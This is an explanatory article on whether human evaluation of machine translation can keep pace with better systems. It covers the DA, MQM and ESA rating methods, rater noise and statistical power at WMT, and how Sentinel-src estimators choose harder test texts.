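# Whether Human Evaluation Can Keep Up with Improving Machine Translation

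## How people score machine translation

Machine translation is the use of computer programs to translate text or speech between languages. To find out how good a program's output is and whether a new version improves on the old one, developers rely mainly on raters, people who read translations and judge them. Raters compare systems. A system is any one source of translations under evaluation, whether a model, an online service or a human translator.

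### Why developers need human ratings

Most sentences have too many correct translations to list. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, give this as the reason automatic metrics (programs that score translations without a human rater) have limited accuracy and the field relies on human judgement.

The most direct use of ratings is to choose between systems. A team that has changed its model asks raters to score the old and new versions' translations of the same texts, and keeps the version with the better average. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) write in *Contrastive ESA* that human evaluation ultimately decides the direction of research and which systems go into use. The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, from its early years as a workshop) also uses ratings to rank systems from many teams.

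Researchers also train many automatic metrics to imitate past human scores, then check them against new ones. WMT (2026) set out to rank the entries in its 2026 metrics task by how closely their scores correlate with those of human raters.

A metric also becomes less useful for evaluation once developers train systems to score well on it. In WMT's automatic ranking for 2025, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in every language pair but one. Human raters ranked it lower and placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, suspect that the automatic ranking favored Shy-hunyuan-MT because its developers had used metrics from the same families as a training signal.

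### From source texts to clusters

For the 2025 WMT campaign, the organisers collected news, social media posts, fiction, dialogues, school exercises and transcripts of online videos, with some variation by language. They took only texts originally written in the source language, because text that is itself a translation distorts the results. They also preferred recent texts, which are less likely to be in the systems' training data. Professional translators then produced a human reference, which raters scored alongside the machine output. Machine output can outscore the human reference, which in 2025 reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had one.

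The organisers divide each text into segments, usually sentences or paragraphs, and each segment gets a score. WMT scored mostly sentences for many years and has kept paragraphs whole since 2024. In 2025 the organisers aimed for about 100 words per segment.

Sixty systems took part in 2025, too many for full human evaluation, so automatic metrics were used to select about 18 per language pair. The raters were mostly professional translators, linguists or paid bilingual speakers. Each task took about an hour and mixed the output of several systems. In most language pairs, two raters scored each segment.

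The organisers average each system's segment scores and sort the systems by that average. They then compare systems two at a time with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between the two systems' scores on each segment, ranks these differences by size, and checks whether those in favour of one system outweigh those in favour of the other. The organisers treat a result as significant if one at least as lopsided would occur less than 5% of the time when the two systems were equally good.

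The organisers use these tests to give each system a rank range. They start at the system's place in the list and extend the range up and down until they reach one that differs significantly from it. Systems whose ranges overlap form a cluster, which the evaluation cannot fully separate. For English to Ukrainian, three systems with averages of 90.3, 90.0 and 89.5 all have the range 1 to 3 and make up the top cluster.

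Clusters can also grow through a chain of overlaps. In the same ranking, places 4 to 16 form a single cluster under the organisers' definition, with averages from 88.4 down to 84.0. The top system in that cluster is significantly better than the bottom one, but there is no point between them where every system above is significantly better than every system below.

### Three ways to score a sentence

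Raters have used three main methods in recent years, and an invented example can show how they differ. The German source is "Die Bäckerei schließt heute schon um drei", which means that the bakery is closing at three today, earlier than usual. System A translates it as "The bakery closes today already at three", which is clumsy but correct. System B's translation, "The bakery opens at three today", is good English but says the bakery opens at the time it closes.

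In **Direct Assessment (DA)**, the rater gives each translation one score from 0 to 100, usually with a slider. *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) tested an early form in which the rater saw a human reference in grey and a system's translation in black, but not the source. The rater scored how adequately the black text expressed the meaning of the grey, so raters needed to know only the target language. Graham and her colleagues hid damaged translations among the real ones and discarded the scores of raters who failed to mark the damaged ones down reliably. Later versions for some language pairs show the source instead of the reference. A DA rater might give A 75 and B 25 without recording why.

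**Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM).** The rater, a trained professional, gives no overall score. The work goes as follows:

- The rater reads the source and the translation in the context of the whole document.
- The rater highlights each error span, a stretch of the translation that is wrong.
- Each span gets a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and so on, with subcategories) and a severity.
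- A program adds up fixed penalties for the errors in the segment.

Freitag and colleagues assign 5 penalty points to a major error, 1 to most minor errors, 0.1 to a minor punctuation error, and 25 to a passage too garbled to analyse. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so a segment's score runs from 0 (perfect) to 25. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart.

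In translation A, the rater marks "today already" as a minor style error, so A scores 1. In translation B, the rater marks "opens" as a major mistranslation and the missing "schon", which hints that three o'clock is early, as a minor omission, so B scores 5 + 1 = 6. Lower is better here, but WMT reports MQM scores with a minus sign so that higher is better.

**Error Span Annotation (ESA)**, which Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper of the same name, combines the other two methods. The rater marks error spans as minor or major, without categories, and tags missing content with a special marker. The rater then scores the segment from 0 to 100. Labels on the scale describe 0 as no meaning preserved, 33 as some, 66 as most, and 100 as perfect meaning and grammar. The score is the rater's own judgment, made with the marked errors in view. In the tutorial for raters, a segment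 with a single minor error scored 80, and one with an error that reversed the meaning scored 20. A rater following these examples might give A an 80 and B a 15.

| Method | What the rater records | Translation A | Translation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | One score from 0 to 100 | 75 | 25 |
| MQM | Error spans with category and severity | 1 minor error: 1 point | 1 major and 1 minor error: 6 points |
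| ESA | Error spans with severity, then a score from 0 to 100 | 80 | 15 |

All three methods score a system by averaging its segment scores. MQM penalties grow with segment length. If a translation with two major errors costs 10 points, the same text repeated twice costs 20, though its quality is the same. An ESA score avoids this because the rater judges the segment as a whole. Otherwise, the two methods weigh errors similarly. When Kocmi and his co-authors looked for the penalties that best reproduced raters' own ESA scores, they found that a major error weighed 4.8 times as much as a minor one, almost the same ratio as in MQM.

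All three methods easily rank A above B. Suppose the developers of B then fix the mistake, and the new version produces "The bakery closes at three today," leaving only the small omission. Under MQM, the two translations tie at 1 point each. Under DA or ESA, the rater has to weigh clumsy wording against a lost nuance, and two careful raters may well disagree about which translation is better.

Agreement is how closely two raters, or one rater on two occasions, judge the same translations. Researchers measure it in several ways, such as counting how often two raters put a pair of translations in the same order, or calculating the correlation between the raters' scores, where 1 means that the scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 that they are unrelated. In the 2025 WMT campaign, the correlation on segments that every rater of a language pair had scored ranged from 0.17 for English to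 Maasai up to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. Part of that range may come from the systems being rated. The average scores of the Arabic systems ranged from 0.9 to 78.5, and raters can easily agree on which translations are useless.

Raters also disagree with themselves. Kocmi's group asked its MQM raters to repeat their work after two months. The raters marked an overlapping error again in only about 30% of cases, and in 8.4% of cases they also chose the same severity and detailed category. High agreement does not prove that a judgement is right, since two raters can overlook the same error.

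### Why WMT changed its method

In 2006 and 2007, WMT used five-point scales for meaning and fluency. From 2008 to 2016, its raters ranked several translations of the same sentence from best to worst. Graham and colleagues objected that a ranking doesn't show how much better the winner is, and that a system could rank higher because it was compared with weak competitors. Direct Assessment (DA) addressed both objections and replaced ranking in 2017.

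In DA, raters give each translation a single number without explaining it. These scores vary a good deal from rater to rater, so DA needs many ratings to give a stable average. Raters also tend to favour translations that sound fluent. In 2022 WMT added fuller descriptions of the quality levels to the scale, a variant called DA+SQM. MQM separates systems better, but it needs trained experts, who are not available for some languages. They can cost twice as much as ordinary bilingual raters, and scoring a segment can cost about ten times as much as with DA. WMT began using MQM to test automatic metrics in 2021, and has also used it for a few language pairs in its main ranking.

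ESA was meant as an affordable compromise. In a test on English to German with 13 systems, Kocmi and colleagues compared ESA, DA+SQM and a new round of MQM with an earlier high-quality MQM evaluation. ESA and the new MQM each put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as the earlier evaluation, and DA+SQM did clearly worse. ESA raters needed a median of 34 seconds per paragraph, compared with 49 for MQM raters. Kocmi and colleagues also faulted DA+SQM for not ranking the human reference first, but this assumes the reference deserves first place, which the 2025 results make doubtful.

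WMT adopted ESA in 2024. According to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), it produced 59 clusters among 114 systems, with about 750 ratings per system. The year before, DA+SQM had produced 37 clusters among the same number of systems, with about 1,400 ratings per system. The texts and systems had also changed, so the organisers warn against crediting ESA with the whole gain.

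The method is still changing. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned contrastive evaluation, in which the rater sees several translations of one source on the same screen. The plan evidently went ahead. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models, cites the findings paper, which is subtitled "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

### The claim that evaluation is falling behind

Freitag and colleagues described the worry behind these changes in 2021, before ESA was introduced. They wrote that single scores from inexperienced raters on isolated sentences can be useful when the translations are poor. With better translations, the signal, meaning the real difference between systems, may "become lost in rater noise or bias". Rater noise is variation in scores that comes from who rated, or when, rather than from the translation. Based on their own comparison of crowd workers with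 professional translators, they recommended MQM.

Four years later, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) raised the same worry about MQM itself in *MQM Re-Annotation*. They describe human evaluation as "in an arms race with translation model quality" and argue that, as systems get better, noise can outweigh the real differences between models and lead developers to the wrong decisions. Their remedy is to have a rater review and correct an existing set of MQM ratings. Both papers come from Google and share an author, Markus Freitag. Both use the warning to motivate a new method, and their experiments do not establish it.

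Small differences are common among good systems. In the 2021 MQM scores for English to German, the second and third best machine systems were 0.08 points apart, which is one minor error in every twelve or thirteen segments. Results from the 2025 WMT campaign suggest that systems are harder to rank when their scores are close. For English to Icelandic, average scores ranged from 10.5 to 87.5, and the 19 systems fell into 14 clusters. For English to Ukrainian, they ranged only from 79.8 to 90.3, and the 19 systems fell into four clusters. Each system had about 400 ratings in both cases, and the raters' scores correlated about equally well (0.69 and 0.64). The comparison is not controlled, because the raters and about half of the systems were different. Also, a developer who cannot separate two systems has not necessarily chosen the wrong one.

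## How rating noise hides a real improvement

The smallest gap an evaluation can detect depends on how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to which system is better. Scores vary between texts, between raters, and from day to day for the same rater. Statisticians write each score as a sum of parts and work out which parts cancel when they subtract one system's score from the other's.

### What goes into a score

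One rater's score for one system's translation of one segment breaks down like this:

score = overall average + system quality + text difficulty + rater strictness + (system × text) + (system × rater) + (text × rater) + remainder

Each part except the overall average raises or lowers the score by some number of points. System quality is the part developers want to know. The parts in brackets are interactions, which are the effects of particular combinations. For example, a system may handle recipes better than its general quality would suggest, a rater may like one system's informal style, and another rater may be harsh on legal texts. The remainder covers everything else, including lapses of attention and changes of mood.

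Suppose the overall average is 80, a difficult text lowers every system's score by 12 points, and a strict rater lowers it by another 8. If that rater scores two systems' translations of the text, both scores drop by the same 20 points and the difference between them does not change. If a different rater scores each system, part of the difference may come from the raters.

| Part of the score | Same text, same rater | Same text, different raters |
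|---|---|---|
| Text difficulty | Cancels | Cancels |
| Rater strictness | Cancels | Stays |
| Text × rater | Cancels | Stays |
| System × text | Stays | Stays |
| System × rater | Stays | Stays |
| Remainder | Stays, once for each system | Stays, once for each system |

Rating more segments averages out the system × text noise and the residual noise. The system × rater noise shrinks only with more raters, because a rater who dislikes one system's style will still dislike it after another hundred segments.

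Differences in how strictly raters score can make a worse system rank above a better one. Freitag and colleagues gave each of their MQM raters the same number of segments from every system, so the raters' averages should have been similar. Instead, they differed from the mean by up to 20% for English to German and up to 30% for Chinese to English. If an old system truly earns 1.0 penalty points per segment and a new one earns 0.8, a rater who is 20% too lenient would give the old system 0.80 and a rater who is 20% too strict would give the new one 0.96, so the worse system would appear better. Having each rater score both systems prevents this.

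Rater noise can be larger than the real differences between translations. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, used repeated ratings of the same translations to separate the two. They analyzed the Direct Assessment scores that WMT collected for translations into English. In 2019, individual scores had a standard deviation (SD, the typical distance from the average) of 28.8 points. Real differences between translations contributed an SD of 19.3 and rater noise an SD of 21.4. Because SDs add as squares, rater noise made up 55% of the variance.

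Correcting for raters' strictness does not remove all the noise in their scores. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) had raters score translations from 1 to 5, then rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between raters and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was still only 0.51.

Systems can also add noise, because many language models give a different answer each time they run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of the difference between two models' scores into a part from the choice of questions and a part from this randomness. When both models answer the same questions, the randomness is typically the larger part. These results come from general tests of language models, so the proportions may differ for translation.

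### Hard to translate and hard to judge

A paired comparison cancels out the difficulty of translating a text, but not the difficulty of judging the translations. A text is hard to translate when systems tend to get it wrong, and a translation is hard to judge when careful raters give it different scores. That disagreement goes into the remainder, where it counts once for each system. Translations of hard texts are often hard to judge too, but a tax form can be hard to translate while its translation is easy to check against the official terms.

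In *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026), seven language models translated five English marketing emails into 15 languages, and five native speakers per language scored each model's handling of 25 marked phrases from 0 to 3. Puns had the lowest average score (1.45) and the lowest agreement between raters (an alpha of 0.31). Holiday references had the highest average score (2.20) but the second-lowest agreement (0.38). Raters agreed slightly more on idioms (0.40), though the models translated them much worse (1.65). The low agreement on holiday references may partly reflect their high scores, since alpha tends to fall when most translations get similar marks.

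In the same study, the variance between phrases was about six times the variance between raters. Every rater scored every model on the same phrases, so both kinds of variance largely cancelled out when the researchers compared models. The top three models, which averaged 2.10, 1.97 and 1.84 on whole emails, still did not differ significantly.

A good rater can also look unreliable after receiving segments that are harder to rate. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) notes that such differences in difficulty may partly explain why raters' scores vary.

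### How many segments a gap requires

Power is the probability that an evaluation detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They calculate how many segments they need from the standard error, which is the typical error in the average difference. It equals the standard deviation of the per-segment difference divided by the square root of the number of segments.

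A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a difference significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out, 2.80 in all. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of segments n gives:

n = 7.85 × (SD / gap)²

Suppose the per-segment difference has an SD of 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A gap of 3 points then requires about 196 segments, a gap of 2 points 442, and a gap of 1 point 1,766. Halving the gap quadruples the work. (The formula applies to tests of the average difference. WMT's Wilcoxon test uses ranks, so its requirements are somewhat different.)

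An SD of 15 for the difference between two systems' scores is a favourable assumption. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) reports SDs of 26 to 29 points for single overall ratings, from both crowd workers and professionals. If two scores have the same SD, the variance of their difference is 2 × SD² × (1 − correlation). With an SD of 28, the two systems' scores would need a correlation of about 0.86 for the difference to have an SD of 15. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 1-point gap would require over 6,000 segments.

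Even perfect raters would not solve the problem, because some translations are better than others and the average score would still depend on which texts were sampled. Wei and Jia calculated that raters with no noise would need to give at least 10,000 ratings to detect a 1-point gap. Their figure is higher than a paired calculation at 80% power would give, because they assumed 95% power and did not pair the scores.

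Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version of the formula that shows how much a second rating of the same translation helps. He wrote it for language models that answer questions, and he splits the squared SD into two parts. The first comes from variation between questions in one model's real advantage over the other, and only adding questions can average it out. The second comes from randomness in each answer, which can be reduced by adding questions or by repeating answers. For translation, the first part corresponds to system × text, and rater noise belongs with the second.

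Suppose the SD of 15 consists of 9 from the first part and 12 from the second (9² + 12² = 15²). Two independent ratings of each translation would halve the second variance. The number of segments needed to detect a 1-point gap would drop from 1,766 to about 1,200, but the number of ratings per system would rise to about 2,400. It is therefore better to use a fixed number of ratings on new segments. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) recommends counting distinct translations, not repeat ratings, as the sample size.

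Segments from one document are not fully independent, because they share a topic, a style and often the same recurring error. Miller shows that the effect of this grouping varies across reading tests with several questions per passage. On one test, the correct standard error of a model's score was three times the figure that ignored the grouping, while on another it was only about 10% larger. It takes nine times as many segments to offset a threefold increase in standard error.

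For a long time, researchers in language processing rarely made such calculations. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed published comparisons and concluded that the most common design for human rating studies was too small to reliably detect the differences researchers usually look for. In the paper's example, 65% of all people prefer system B to system A. A sample of 100 people shows a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 does so only about 30% of the time.

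*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, gives the median size of a human evaluation as 100 generated texts. With an SD of 15, an evaluation that small has at least 80% power to detect a gap only if the gap is 4.2 points or more.

### Wrong signs and inflated gains

An evaluation that is too small causes other problems besides missed gains. The table shows what happens when the new version is truly 1 point better and the standard deviation of the per-segment difference is 15.

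| Segments | Chance of a significant result | Chance that the worse version has the higher average | Smallest gap that is significant | Average size of a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 25% | 2.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 400 | 27% | 9% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| 1,766 | 80% | 0.3% | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |

With 400 segments, the standard error is 0.75 points, so a gap must exceed 1.47 points to be significant. The evaluation can therefore detect this 1-point gain only when chance inflates the estimate by at least 47%, and the significant estimates are on average nearly double the true gain.

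Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error and a significant result of exaggerated size a Type M (magnitude) error. They advise researchers to assume a realistic true effect, taken from outside the study, and calculate how often each error would occur if the study were repeated many times.

Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people which reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter. The result was statistically significant, but they judged from earlier research on birth ratios that any true difference was probably below 0.3 points. If the difference were 0.3 points, about 40% of the significant results from studies like this one would have the wrong sign, and the significant results would overstate the size of the difference by a factor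 of 25 on average.

Translation evaluations are usually far from that extreme. In the 400-segment case, the worse version has the higher average 9% of the time, but it is *significantly* ahead in only about one evaluation in 2,000. About one in 500 significant results has the wrong sign. A team that keeps whichever version scored higher therefore has a 9% chance of choosing the worse one, while a team that waits for significance mainly risks missing gains or overestimating them. Gelman and Carlin similarly found that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, but wrong signs among significant results become a problem only when it falls below about 10%.

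Other statisticians doubt that these calculations are useful in practice. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they do not help researchers design studies properly or interpret results, and recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a chosen minimum. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, cites a later remark by Gelman that he would not use the method in practice and saw its value as mainly rhetorical. These objections concern the routine use of the two error rates and do not affect the arithmetic in the table.

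### Why better systems need larger evaluations

As systems improve, the gap between them shrinks, and how the required sample changes depends on whether the noise shrinks too. Suppose an old system makes 1.0 errors per segment on average and a new one makes 0.8, and the errors occur randomly and independently. The error counts then follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the difference between the two counts has a variance of 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8. With a gap of 0.2, the formula gives a required sample of about 353 segments.

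If both systems halve their errors, to 0.5 and 0.4 per segment, the new one still makes 20% fewer. But the gap is now 0.1 and the variance 0.9, so the evaluation needs about 706 segments. Segments where neither system makes an error don't help distinguish the systems, and their share rises from 17% to 41%. Easy test sets have the same effect.

The result changes if the noise follows a different rule:

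| What happens to noise when both error rates halve | SD of the difference | Segments needed |
|---|---|---|
| It halves too | 1.34 → 0.67 | 353, as before |
| It follows the random error counts | 1.34 → 0.95 | 706 |
| It stays constant, because rater noise dominates | 1.34 → 1.34 | 1,413 |

Raters who overlook errors increase the number of segments an evaluation needs, just as better systems do. If they miss half of all errors at random, they record 0.5 and 0.4 errors per segment when the true rates are 1.0 and 0.8, and the evaluation again needs 706 segments. If the systems have also halved their errors, it needs 1,413.

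Raters often miss errors. When Riley and colleagues had professional raters recheck their own MQM annotations, the raters added 30% to 41% more errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), experts without time pressure marked 4.66 errors per segment in English to Russian translations from WMT's 2024 campaign, while the original raters had marked 0.65. Some of that difference may be because the experts were stricter, and raters do not miss errors purely at random, so the sevenfold gap does not directly imply that evaluations need samples seven times as large.

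In Wei and Jia's figures, rater noise did not shrink along with the differences between translations. Between 2016 and 2019, the SD of real quality across translations fell from 24.4 to 19.3 points, while the SD of rater noise rose from 17.5 to 21.4. This is only suggestive evidence of how the noise behaves, since the raters, texts and systems changed every year, and most of the shift happened between 2016 and 2017.

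### What happens to a series of improvements

A team developing a translation system usually tries many changes, most of them small, and each decision to keep or reject one sets the starting point for the next.

If the SD is 15, a team that adopts a change only when it is significantly better on 400 segments will discard a real 1-point gain 73% of the time. If the team tests five such gains, it will adopt one or two on average, and there is a 21% chance that it will adopt none. After five failures, it may conclude that the approach is exhausted. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* warns of this kind of mistake in studies of whether machines match human translators, where too small a sample can produce a false tie.

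The same rule also gives a worthless change a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. If a team tests ten worthless changes separately, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. A real gain that passes will probably look smaller in the next evaluation, because the first one overestimated it, and the team may then look for a fault that does not exist.

Other decision rules would serve the team better. If it tested the five gains together, and they added up to 5 points, it would need only about 71 segments to detect them, though a harmful change could go unnoticed among the good ones. Alternatively, the team could keep whichever version has the higher average. It would then keep a real 1-point gain 91% of the time instead of 27%, but it would also adopt half of all changes that make no difference and 9% of those that make the system 1 point worse. That may be acceptable for a change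 that is free to run, but not for one that doubles the cost of every translation.

The number of wrong decisions depends on the noise, the decision rule, how many of the team's changes are real improvements, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. When the worse system gets the higher average, the true gap is usually small, so each mistake loses little quality, but a team that makes one every few weeks can still lose several points a year.

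### Where the argument fails

Large gaps between systems are easy to detect. With an SD of 15, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 18 segments. When systems' average scores are as spread out as they were for English to Icelandic in 2025, noise matters only in comparisons between systems with similar averages.

The argument also weakens if noise falls as quality improves. In *A Bayesian approach to translators' reliability assessment*, Miccheli, Leban and colleagues (2022) studied more than 74,000 professional translation jobs that a reviewer had checked for errors. They first modelled the reviewer's influence as points added to the true score, but decided that a multiplier fitted better. A strict reviewer might, for example, count 20% more errors than average. On that model, a reviewer's influence shrinks in proportion to the number of errors, as in the first row of the table above, and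 better systems need no more segments than worse ones. A multiplier can also change the size of the gap between two systems scored by the same rater, but cannot reverse it.

Van Doren and colleagues similarly found that agreement was moderate for the strong models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and more variable for the weaker ones, which they attribute partly to inconsistent output.

Neither result settles the matter. Miccheli and colleagues studied whole documents translated by humans, with one review each. They had to model about 20% of the jobs separately because the reviewer recorded no error that counted towards the score, and proportional noise can't turn a positive score into zero. As systems improve, more segments will score zero, either because the translation is perfect or because the reviewer missed something, and proportional noise doesn't describe those scores.

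A gap too small to detect may also be too small to matter. Wei and Jia grant that knowing about a small difference may not always be useful, but many techniques bring only small improvements, and they argue that researchers who cannot detect these will not know which techniques work. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann found that most comparisons in a large Microsoft collection were underpowered. They recommend giving up early on pairs of systems that show little difference, which means accepting that some gaps are not worth detecting.

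An average score alone cannot show whether users would care about an improvement. A new version that scores 1 point higher on average might be slightly smoother in every sentence, which few readers would notice. Or it might be identical in 49 segments out of 50 and 50 points better in the last one, because it no longer drops the "not" from a warning. Only the second change could prevent an accident. A team that worries about such errors can count them directly, but because they are rare, this also takes many segments.

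In other cases, a team can decide in advance how large a gain would change its choice and test for that, as *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* proposes. Suppose it decides that a gain of 1 point or less does not justify switching. If a version's true gain is 3 points, showing that it exceeds this limit takes as many segments as detecting a 2-point gap, or about 442 with an SD of 15.

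## Choosing texts hard enough to separate good systems

Raters can't tell which of two systems is better on a text if both produce the same correct translation. Harder texts give systems more chances to make mistakes, and a team can choose them before paying for any ratings.

### Scores that crowd the top of the scale

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that most scores bunch at the top and no longer reflect differences in ability. The highest ESA score is 100, so two systems that both translate a sentence perfectly get the same score, even if one would do much better on a harder sentence.

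Easy segments also dilute the differences that hard ones reveal. Suppose two systems get identical scores on 70% of the segments. On the other 30%, the better system leads by 5 points on average, and the difference has an SD of 15. Over the whole set the lead is only 1.5 points, and a team needs about 254 segments to detect it with 80% power. If the team rates only hard segments, it needs about 71. In practice, easy segments also add noise and no information, because one rater may give a flawless sentence 100 and another 95.

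The test set of the 2024 WMT campaign was easy for the best systems. In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) found that the best system for each language scored between 90 and 100 on almost every text. From English to Spanish, the top systems made hardly any errors. Across all systems, 20.7% of the translations got the full 100 points, and in the part of the campaign that used MQM, 57.7% got a perfect score.

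Some of these perfect scores probably went to imperfect translations, since Popov and colleagues' experts later marked many errors that the campaign's raters had not. Harder texts do not make raters more attentive, so they can remove only the perfect scores that result from texts being too easy.

### Predicting difficulty from the source text

To build a harder test set, a team has to find hard texts in a large pool without paying people to rate translations of all of them. Proietti and colleagues therefore tried to predict difficulty from the source text alone.

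The difficulty of a text for one system and one target language is the score that the system's translation receives, so a text whose translation scores 60 is harder than one whose translation scores 90. The definition is relative because the same text can be harder to translate into some languages than others, and harder for some systems than others. A difficulty estimator is a program that predicts this score without using any translation.

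Their most accurate estimators belong to a family called Sentinel-src. Perrella and other researchers built the first one in 2024 to study how far a program could guess human ratings from features of the source text, without looking at the translation it was supposed to be judging. That is a fault in a metric, but it is exactly what a difficulty estimator should do. The training works as follows:

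- The program starts as XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, with a small added network that outputs one number.
- It reads a source segment, predicts a score, and adjusts itself to reduce the squared difference from the score a human rater gave to some translation of that segment.
- The same segment returns many times with different systems' scores, so the prediction moves towards their average.
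- Training begins with Direct Assessment scores, of which there are many, and ends with MQM scores.

Sentinel-src-24 learned from ratings up to 2023, so the 2024 test set was a fair test for it. Sentinel-src-25 also learned from the 2024 ratings.

To judge an estimator, the researchers rank the texts for each system and language pair, once by predicted difficulty and once by human score. They compare the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of texts in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers then average tau over systems and languages.

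On the 2024 ESA scores, Sentinel-src-24 reached 0.182, compared with 0.121 for text length alone, 0.080 for the complexity of the sentence structure, and −0.040 for word rarity. The negative value means that texts with rarer words were, if anything, slightly easier. Two large language models asked to rate difficulty, GPT-4o and Command A, did worse than text length, with values from 0.072 to 0.104.

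If ties are ignored, a value of 0.182 means the estimator puts about 59% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. An estimator that gives each text a single score for all systems and languages cannot do much better. The researchers built such a score by averaging the human ratings themselves across systems and languages, and it reached only 0.224. Most of the variation in the ratings came from particular systems, particular languages and the raters.

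Proietti and colleagues then tested the estimators by using them to select hard texts. They used each method to pick the hardest quarter of the 2024 test set and checked how human raters had scored the translations of those texts.

| How the quarter was picked | Average ESA score | Translations scoring 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 84.4 | 21.0% |
| By Command A's difficulty rating | 83.0 | 16.1% |
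| By text length | 82.7 | 14.1% |
| By Sentinel-src-24 | 79.1 | 12.1% |
| By translating with four models and scoring the output with a metric | 78.3 | 13.3% |
| By the human scores, averaged over systems and languages | 74.9 | 13.3% |

Sentinel-src-24 lowered the average score by 5.3 points, a little over half the drop possible with perfect knowledge of the average scores. On the MQM scores, the average penalty rose from 2.5 to 5.1 points. The method that translates every text first did about as well but needs far more computing. The gains also depend on the pool of texts, because even the hardest quarter of an easy set contains many easy texts. Most language pairs shared the same 634 English source texts.

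The researchers also read 200 source texts that Sentinel-src-25 had rated. The hard ones were often headlines, had complicated constructions, or contained reported speech. One of the hardest in the 2024 set was "City get a nice easy draw at home", which is short and uses only common words. To translate it, a system has to work out that City is probably a football club and that the draw decides its next opponent. The easiest texts were single words, such as "Washington", or strings of short, simple sentences.

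### Hard texts at WMT 2025

Kocmi and colleagues used this method in the 2025 WMT campaign. They used Sentinel-src-25 to score each paragraph of the documents they had collected, averaged the scores within each document, and selected the documents with the hardest averages. This keeps documents whole, but it can exclude a document with one very hard paragraph among many easy ones. They then read the chosen texts and removed the garbled ones, because garbled text also tends to be translated badly.

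They selected by difficulty only for news, social media posts and speech, because they had too little material in the other domains to discard any. For English news, they had already limited the pool to opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than event reports. For speech, they took short clips from about 2,700 online videos per language, discarded 90% of them after difficulty sampling, and then rejected about two thirds of the rest by hand.

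After the systems had translated the texts, the organisers made a second selection and sent raters only the half on which the systems' outputs differed most, measured by how many short character sequences the translations shared. Selecting for difference is a more direct way to separate systems than selecting for difficulty, because a text that every system gets wrong in the same way is hard but does not help rank them.

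The scores left more room at the top of the scale than in 2024. For most segments, at least one system still produced a nearly perfect translation, but the best machine system averaged above 90 in only five of the 14 language pairs with ESA scores.

Fiction texts were not selected for difficulty, and the best systems scored near the maximum on them, averaging 98.3 from English to Chinese and 98.4 from English to Japanese, compared with 83.7 and 86.3 on speech. This is weak evidence that selection works, since speech was hard partly because systems translated automatic transcripts with errors. Kocmi and colleagues also suspect that raters who look for errors give high marks to a correct translation of a story even if it loses the author's voice.

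Scores can also bunch at the bottom. In translation from English to Egyptian Arabic, nine systems averaged between 0.9 and 3.7 points and formed a single cluster. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety. A harder test set would only push their scores closer to zero.

Even on texts chosen to be hard for machines, the human references reached the top cluster in only six of 15 language pairs. The six were English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean, and Japanese to Chinese. The reference ranked first alone in all of these except Korean, and for Icelandic it led the best machine system by about 10 points. From English to Chinese, the reference averaged 82.1 and ten machine systems ranked above it.

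Kocmi and colleagues offer two explanations: translation is hard for people too, and raters may have preferred the machines' style or word choice. They add that the professional translations did not necessarily get the extra revision that a published book or sworn translation receives. A translation researcher who re-rated 40 of the English-to-Serbian documents concluded that the official scores may have undervalued the human translation, but still found it clearly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

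The choice of texts is unlikely to explain why the human references did poorly. In the 2024 data, Proietti and colleagues found that texts hard for one machine system were more likely to be hard for another (correlations of 0.151 to 0.221) than for a human translator (0.109 to 0.137). An estimator trained mostly on ratings of machine output should therefore pick texts that are harder for machines than for people, which would favor the human references.

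### Searching for, generating and rewriting hard texts

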